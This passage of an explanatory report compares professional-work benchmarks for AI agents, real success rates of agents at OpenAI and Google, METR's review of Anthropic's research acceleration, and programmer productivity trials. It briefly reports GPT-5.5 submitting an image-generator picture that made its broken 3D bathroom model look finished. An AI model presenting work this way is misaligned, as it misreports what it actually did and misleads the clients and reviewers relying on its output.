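Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each went through about five human reviews. OpenAI compares models on a public set of 220. The paper gives two different averages for how long these tasks take a professional, 6.7 and 9.5 hours, with a median of 5 hours.

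Brand and Burnham summarise one task in which the agent is an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. The benchmark also includes a human professional's quote for the same request.

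Another expert from the same occupation then compares the two quotes without knowing which one came from a model. The expert ranks one above the other or declares a tie, and explains why in writing. A win or a tie counts as a success for the agent. If the agent's prices are right but it has overlooked a standard, the expert will probably prefer the professional's quote. If both quotes are correct, the expert may choose between them on layout. No client sees either quote, so the result doesn't show which one a client would have accepted.

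This is a slow way to score a benchmark. For the launch results, each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because outputs from OpenAI's models contained many em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name.

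The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, helped by its attractive documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%, counting ties, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

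### What a GDPval score leaves uncertain

Two experts judging the same comparison agreed on which piece of work was better 71% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50% agreement. OpenAI also asked a new group of experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged GPT-5's work to be better than the professional's in 23% of the ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the professional's in nearly all the rest.

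Work that loses a comparison may still be good enough for an employer to use. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use. About 3% of the ratings for lost comparisons were catastrophic, for faults such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is up to 2% of all its work. A win rate doesn't reflect how serious these failures are. A company whose agent sends a hundred documents a day would have to find the one or two dangerous ones.

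Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a model would save if a professional checked its work and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review the model's output. The model's win rate was 39%, so the calculation assumes that the professional redoes the other 61% of tasks. The expected time per task is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The model works 90 times as fast as the professional, but after review and rework, using it makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been slower than without any help.

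If review times stayed the same, GPT-5.4's success rate of 83% would make the professional about 2.2 times as fast. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every unsatisfactory result and then redoes the task from scratch, although repairing a nearly finished document may be quicker.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Its makers bought finished work from freelancers instead of asking experts to invent tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They removed categories that need physical work, a team or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

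Freelancers in the remaining categories sold the team samples of past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample consisted of a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. After several rounds of checking and adding a few projects from other sources, the team had 240 projects in 23 categories. Many involve video, 3D models, architecture, graphic design or audio. The median project took 11.5 hours and earned the freelancer $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

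In one project, the client wants new designs for an apartment. The agent receives a scan of the official floor plan, photographs and some measurements. It has to redraw the plan to scale and produce three bathroom designs, each with realistic pictures and samples of the finishes. It must also propose six furniture layouts, choose one, and draw the lighting, sockets and floor finishes for it. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

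An evaluator then opens the agent's files beside the freelancer's and chooses one of three ratings:

1. A reasonable client would reject the agent's work, because it meets the brief less well or is of much lower quality.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work.
3. It meets the same standard as a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

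Three evaluators rate each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Evaluators forgive a minor flaw in the agent's work if the freelancer's work has a similar one. They give no partial credit, so an agent that produces six good furniture layouts but an inaccurate floor plan fails the project.

In this project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the picture and the model side by side. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed model of the three AI systems shown, but its work would not have satisfied a client either.

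The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but this is only weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Better evidence is that Mazeika and colleagues checked every acceptance themselves. They also re-examined 50 projects chosen at random and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

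### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product. It completed six small projects, 2.5% of the total, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all agents, the successes were mostly in audio, image-making, writing and data collection, and included sound effects for a retro video game.

The newest results date from July 2026, according to Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026). Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The first reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder, that score covered only the 218 projects the testers had evaluated when the US government restricted access to the model.

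Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margins of error. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus, so chance can't explain the rise since launch. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are five projects apart, and their order could easily be due to chance.

The testers also improved the conditions, so better models account for only part of the rise. In the first tests, agents working on a simulated desktop had an hour per project by default, and no attempt could cost more than $30. The July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

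Two comparisons suggest that the models themselves improved a good deal. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software than the launch models, but it still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, counting the failed attempts, compared with the $633 the average freelancer earned. The $950 is an upper limit because the testers set the budget so that most attempts would finish within it, but it doesn't include the cost of checking the work.

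### Cluttered files and long checklists

In GDPval and the RLI, the agent receives the files it needs and hardly any others. APEX-Agents also includes irrelevant files. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts to create and grade training data, had professionals write the benchmark's 480 tasks, which come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder holds details of the breach and articles on the law, but also another client's files and material on privacy laws from outside Europe.

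The agent has no access to the web, and about 90% of the tasks end in a written answer. Another AI model checks the result against a rubric of specific facts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%.

JobBench, which a team led from the University of Washington released in May 2026, is built from duties that workers want AI to do. In an earlier survey called Workbank, more than 1,500 workers rated the duties in their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do them. Li and colleagues selected 35 occupations with average ratings above 3 and high total pay. Annotators recruited online then drafted 130 tasks, with AI help, from the duties that workers wanted to delegate. The published ranking uses only the harder half, which has 65 tasks.

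Both GDPval and JobBench have a task for technical sales representatives. The GDPval task asks the agent to revise a quotation using lists of prices and freight charges. For JobBench, the agent has to verify certifications and assemble a whole bid from a request, a site survey, internal prices, a product catalogue and a competitor's quote. These files may contradict each other, so the agent also has to find the right information and reconcile the conflicts.

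JobBench grades each task on 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, which it groups into chains. An agent's score is the share of the total weight it earns, as with the rubrics that companies use in training, but it earns a chain's weight only by meeting every criterion in the chain. For example, a chain might require the agent to find the certificate a client demands, notice that one product's certificate has expired, and offer a different product. An agent that offers the right product without checking the certificates gets nothing for that chain.

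Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7%. Like the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, these figures are the average share of available points earned, not the share of tasks completed.

### Can AI models do the grading?

JobBench uses an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to apply its criteria. Li and colleagues compared Grok's scores with those of the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 and found differences of no more than 0.7 points. This shows that Grok is a good substitute for Opus here, but not that experts would agree with either model's scores.

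The RLI adjusted an AI judge until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as human evaluators did. It then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but misjudged how well they performed and how fast they were improving. Human evaluators found that Opus 4.8 completed about two and a half times as many projects as the earlier systems, while the judge put the figure at about six times. The Center for AI Safety attributes these errors to the judge's weakness with professional software. For example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake.

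The same problem is probably smaller for JobBench and APEX-Agents, whose criteria mostly concern facts and numbers in text. But if an AI judge's standards gradually loosened, scores would rise just as they would if agents had improved, and only repeated comparison with human experts would reveal the difference.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | Typical output | What counts as success | Recent top score |
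|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | An expert prefers it to a professional's work, or calls a tie | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| JobBench, main set | Analyses based on several files | Points for each complete chain of criteria | 46% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Written answers | An AI model finds the required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
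| Remote Labor Index | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | 16% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The results in the table come from different models, but a single model's results can vary just as widely. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 2.5% of the RLI's projects, though it used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval.

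Task length probably does not explain the difference in success rates, although the average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a success rate of 71% at 7 hours would fall only to 42% at 29 hours. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as human time increased, so a time horizon would be meaningless there. (Each model had between 15 and 38 successes, too few to measure a slope precisely.) Agents fail at some jobs that are quick for people, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates do fall steadily with task length.

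The kind of output matters much more. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the early RLI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Agents delivered 8-second videos when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and houses whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. A person would notice such faults by looking at the result, but the agents were bad at checking visual work. GDPval had a milder version of this problem, with stray black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. When OpenAI told the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

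An RLI project also has more parts that can go wrong. Most GDPval tasks end in a single file, whereas the apartment project needs well over a dozen drawings and pictures. If a project has ten essential parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole project only 11% of the time. A small improvement in reliability would have a large effect, since an agent that got each part right 90% of the time would complete 35% of such projects.

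Clear instructions also raise scores. In one experiment, OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out hints such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem, and GPT-5 did worse. JobBench gives a rough measure of how much untidy material lowers scores. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on its easier tasks, which cover the same occupations but have fewer conflicting files and need no web search. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on the main set and 83% on GDPval, so untidy material and harder reasoning could account for more than half of the gap.

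Elicitation, or how well testers bring out what a model can do, affects scores on all four benchmarks. Many of the 79 tools in APEX-Agents repackage standard programming libraries that models already know, and Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent would do better without them. On JobBench's management tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 14.1%, 23.5% or 30.2%, depending only on which of three agent programs ran it.

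Finally, the makers of these benchmarks influenced the scores when they decided which tasks to keep:

- The RLI leaves out content writing and related categories because AI can already do many of those projects.
- Mercor used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder.
- JobBench discarded a task unless several agents, over all their attempts, had met more than 90% of its rubrics between them.

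The first two choices lower scores, and the third raises them. For example, if writing made up a fifth of the freelance market and Fable 5 could do 70% of it, adding writing to the RLI would raise Fable 5's automation rate from 15.8% to about 27%. A single score is therefore hard to interpret as the share of remote work that agents can do. Changes in scores over time on a fixed set of projects are more informative, as long as the testing conditions also stay the same.

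### The same agents in different fields

Benchmarks differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the occupation. A fairer comparison gives the same agents tasks from several departments under the same conditions. The Agent Company did this in December 2024 with software, administrative, finance and personnel tasks in one simulated firm, but agents have changed a great deal since then. JobBench allows a similar comparison with newer agents. The next table shows the average percentage of points earned by three models. The two Claude models were released in May 2025 and April 2026 and used the same agent program.

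| Field | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gain | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and media | 35.6 | 64.2 | 28.6 | 50.2 |
| Office administration | 16.0 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Architecture and engineering | 14.7 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 40.9 |
| Business and finance | 27.8 | 46.1 | 18.3 | 47.7 |
| Computing and mathematics | 21.4 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 39.4 |
| Management | 15.2 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 30.5 |

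Coding ability did not put computing far ahead. Both newer models scored lower in computing than in office administration, and Claude's gain in computing was the smallest of the six.

The numbers are too rough to show that agents are worse at computing. The main set has only 65 tasks in ten occupational groups, so a typical field has six or seven. Nobody has checked that the criteria are equally strict in every field, so a field could have a low average just because its annotators wrote harder rubrics. Gains between the two Claude models are somewhat safer to compare across fields than the scores themselves, because both models were graded on the same tasks and criteria.

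Still, the results fit those of the MIT study of written assignments, where agents' results on computing tasks were similar to those on other tasks once the format was the same. JobBench's computing tasks come from occupations such as web administration and involve many documents, and the agent has no test suite to check its answers. Agents' lead in coding may therefore depend less on the occupation than on being able to run the work and see whether it succeeds. If so, coding benchmarks could overstate agents' ability even in other parts of a programmer's job.

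Of the two newest models, Opus 4.7 scored higher overall and led by 14 points in arts and media, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead in business and finance. Both had their lowest scores in management, even though the tasks covered only managers' documents and not their conversations.

### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents in February 2026 and concluded that very high scores would not mean agents could do whole jobs. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. It can't ask the client for clarification or revise the work after feedback, and it doesn't need to know a company's policies or strategy. They liken the three to SWE-bench Verified, which also tests only a small part of a software engineer's job. They expect progress to change office work as coding agents have changed programming, with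 people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Scores have risen since then, from 74% to 83% on GDPval and from 4% to nearly 16% on the RLI. This doesn't weaken their argument, which is about what the tasks leave out and would hold even if scores reached 100%. But they reasonably expected the RLI to be the last of the three to reach its ceiling, and its top score almost quadrupled in five months, which shows that a very low score can be a poor guide to the near future.

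The RLI is the hardest case for their view, because most of its projects are complete pieces of work that somebody paid for. A freelancer whose clients send full instructions and want one finished file could lose those orders to an agent that passes. But Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief was complete, asking the freelancers for any missing details. In the original jobs, the client and the freelancer may have worked out some of those details together. The team accepts that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded.

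They also claim, more ambitiously, that an AI system that could do all current remote work without having trained narrowly for it would probably have the same general abilities as people and could learn new jobs as they arose. A calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums but couldn't learn the jobs they took next. The claim is plausible for a system that can do all remote work, but it helps little in interpreting one that completes a sixth of the projects, mainly because nobody knows which abilities the other five-sixths need.

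Some of the benchmarks' makers could gain from particular results. OpenAI sells several of the models it tests on GDPval, although it published a launch result in which a competitor came first. Scale AI and Mercor sell expert data to AI companies, so they may benefit when a benchmark shows that models still have much to learn from experts. JobBench comes mainly from universities. These interests don't show that any result is wrong, but they make independent checking more valuable. Outsiders can inspect all of the APEX-Agents tasks and 220 of GDPval's, but only 10 of the RLI's. Keeping the other RLI projects private prevents developers from training on them, but it also makes the results harder to verify.

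All four benchmarks leave large parts of the economy untested. None of them includes physical work, so an agent might write a nurse's report but would not have to move a patient. GDPval and JobBench include managers' documents, but no task involves settling a dispute between two employees or persuading someone to stay. The RLI excludes tutoring, customer service and project management because they require contact with other people, and most legal work because the files contain personal information. JobBench covers only document-heavy work in the United States and warns against using it to decide whether AI can replace workers. Every task is also finished within a single assignment, so the benchmarks provide no evidence about work that relies on long familiarity, such as an accountant spotting odd figures in the accounts of a client she has had for ten years.

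## From benchmark scores to work done

If coding benchmarks predict success in any paid work, they should predict it at AI companies, where much of the work is programming and staff use agents all day. OpenAI and Google published data on this in 2026, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. Trials and surveys of programmers add evidence on whether people who use agents get more done.

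### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has reported twice on how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. For the first report, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcomes of coding sessions. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

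The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. The rates for technical questions and for training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

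| Task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. Writing it is programming, yet agents did worse at it than at anything else in the table. The broader categories show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A high coding score therefore doesn't reliably predict success even at other programming. The serving tasks may have been longer than the rest or required more knowledge of OpenAI's private systems.

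These rates are less reliable than a test score. An AI classifier can accept work that an expert would reject, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also removes much of the work that is hard to judge. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The same kind of selection affects the success rates in Anthropic's records of Claude.ai conversations.

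Google released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, but says some components of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses both companies' data to argue that people badly misread METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because Naam allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

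Naam then compares these horizons with benchmark estimates for the same companies' models. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at roughly six hours. The original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can complete. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

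Naam estimates the nine hours and the six hours from scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's general index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Such conversions can be wrong. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used one to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. In earlier models, the 50% horizon was between four and eleven times the 80% horizon, so 87 hours should correspond to an 80% horizon of 8 to 22 hours. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows about 4 hours. The two methods clearly disagree, though the 4 hours may be too low because METR's suite had few tasks long enough for this model.

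The choice of an 80% bar also affects the result. METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon for OpenAI's agents if we assume that every task is as long as the geometric midpoint of its range, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
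| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October line reaches 80% at 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted estimate. The match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation uses OpenAI's unadjusted rates and extends the line to tasks much shorter than those it is based on. But the calculation reproduces his finding that the 80% horizon has hardly changed, and it has the 50% horizon growing slightly faster than METR's long-run trend of a doubling every six to seven months. Agents at OpenAI improved mostly on longer tasks, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on METR's suite.

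In METR's 2025 paper, time horizons at 50% success are four to six times as long as those at 80%. By that ratio, Naam's benchmark figure of nine hours at 80% corresponds to about 35 to 53 hours at 50%, which agrees with press reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. If the benchmark figure at 50% is 40 hours, the gap is about 18-fold, roughly half the gap at 80%.

The gap has also widened less at 50% than at 80%. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as reported for METR's November update, they doubled 1.9 times from March to October, while OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times. The gap at 50% therefore grew by about half. The gap at 80% roughly tripled, assuming that benchmark horizons grew at the same pace at both success rates.

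### Who would be doing the task?

METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and in its small comparison such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, an hour in those estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's, and part of the gap is a difference in units. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but argues that it is too small to explain the gap.

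| Comparison | Gap | If insiders are 5 times as fast | If insiders are 18 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 80% success | 41 | 8 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, 80% success | 33 | 7 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, 50% success | 18 | 4 | 1.0 |

At the 50% bar, the choice of whom to time could explain between a little over half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) and all of it. At the 80% bar, agents still do worse than the benchmarks suggest, whichever ratio is right. However, the ratios come from only four tasks in one of METR's repositories, and OpenAI says only that its estimate is the time a human would take. If that means an ordinary programmer rather than an OpenAI researcher, the correction doesn't apply and Naam's gap remains.

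Counting only the tasks that agents finish alone makes them look less useful than they are. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved some human help in October, as over half did earlier in the year, agents would have finished about 70% of these tasks with or without help, although only 35% count as autonomous successes. METR's horizons also exclude human help, so this rule can't explain the gap between the two measures. But it may explain why OpenAI's staff value agents with such short horizons. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would prefer the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

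Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can reliably do nine hours of an OpenAI researcher's work. His claim that the gap is more than thirtyfold is much less certain, because it depends on a reconstructed benchmark score, an 80% threshold, and an assumption about who the estimates describe.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November, two weeks before OpenAI's update, METR published a report that seems to suggest the opposite. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October, including training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of the company's code. Zvi quotes the report's main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure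 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes models Anthropic had not yet released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left those models out, gave 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but stressed how uncertain that share is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably comes from companies raising their spending and other inputs faster, but do not determine how much AI contributed.

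Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR's staff also disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

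The report is compatible with Naam's short horizons. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous work. A researcher who splits a day's work into 15-minute pieces and checks each one can gain a lot from an agent that would fail to do the whole day's work alone.

It also provides less evidence about other kinds of work than the headline suggests. METR measured Anthropic's research by how fast its models' benchmark scores rose. Those benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to verify, so METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. If companies are only getting faster at improving their models on such tasks, the pace of Anthropic's index would double even if the models' judgement improved no faster than before. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would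 make the later pace look more impressive. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration to come, if agents take over more of the research.

### Research without a clear specification

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small experiment that tested agents on less well-specified tasks. Researchers who had written two as yet unpublished AI papers supplied their main research questions. Each question went to a leading agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on it. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

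The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers pointed out the same faults the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

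Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. But they had already spent months on these questions, so they could judge the work much better than a classifier could.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas, while models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of these researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

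### Why a 50% success rate can be a low bar

The 80% horizon matters because many jobs require a long series of steps to go right. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known chart counts a model as able to do tasks it fails half the time. Some readers took METR's result of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview to mean that the model had exhausted the test. Marcus replies that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%.

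Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a ten-part freelance project. If a job has n steps, each with an independent chance p of going right, and one mistake ruins the whole job, the chance of finishing it is

P(all steps succeed) = pⁿ

The second column of the next table applies this to 20 steps. The other columns assume that a perfect check catches each mistake at once and that the agent can retry that step, with the same chance of success each time.

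| Success on each attempt | No second attempts | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 85% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | more than 99% |
| 99% | 82% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

An agent that gets 80% of steps right will almost never complete the job unaided, while one that gets 99% right usually will. But with an immediate and accurate check, the 80% agent can complete the job more often than the 99% agent does without one (85% of the time against 82%). Programmers often have such a check because they can run the code. This may be a large part of why agents are useful in software despite their mistakes.

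The retry columns are optimistic because an agent that misunderstands a step may make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 did on the tasks in METR's suite it failed in every run. The column without retries can be too pessimistic because many mistakes don't ruin a job, and some cancel out or are discovered later.

Marcus's objection is more about the level of ability than the rate of progress. If success rates always fell equally steeply with task length, the 50%, 80% and 95% horizons would all double at the same pace, and requiring a higher success rate would only lower the line on the chart. The OpenAI figures suggest that the steepness can change. Between March and October the slope flattened, and the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. When this happens, a chart of 50% horizons can overstate how soon people will be able to hand over work without checking it.

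Marcus also expected that Claude Mythos Preview would complete less than 20% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and perhaps less than 10%. The best result reported by July was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. That fits his view that a model's ability to complete long software tasks is weak evidence that it can do whole jobs.

Replacing the 50% success threshold with a 99% threshold would be very hard. Kwa estimates in his note for METR that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails about three tasks in 300, and has a 5% chance of failing none. With 30 tasks, it would most likely fail none, and so would many less reliable models. Covering ten ranges of length would take 3,000 tasks, more than ten times as many as METR had in January 2026.

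The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them have a broken scoring program or unfair instructions, even a perfect agent can score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. Kwa adds that tasks must be varied and realistic enough to include the unusual cases that would make an agent fail in practice. Companies with millions of real sessions have more data than any benchmark maker, but they don't have a correct score for every session.

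### Do programmers get more done?

A randomised trial avoids the problem of judging success, because it can measure how long people take with and without AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, by Becker and colleagues. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

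The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, but after the study the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result is too old to measure current tools, and these developers were unusually hard to help because they already knew their projects very well. But the models they used had coding scores that were impressive at the time, and they still did not save the developers time. The developers' mistaken belief may stay relevant longer than the slowdown, because most evidence on productivity is still self-reported.

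METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but it no longer worked well. In February 2026, METR explained that some developers had declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and she holds back the tasks it speeds up, the trial will show no benefit. Timing tasks has also become harder, because a developer may run several agents at once and do something else while the agents work. METR decided to redesign the study.

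METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much more value they created with AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question or group. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large, including the results of its own trial.

Anthropic's figures show that the answer depends a lot on what one measures. They cover different periods and starting points, so the comparison is approximate.

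| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Productivity with the best internal model, as staff estimate it | about 12 times |
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' effective output, as Kwa infers it from the code | more than 2 times |
| Rate of progress on the company's benchmark index | 1.9 times |

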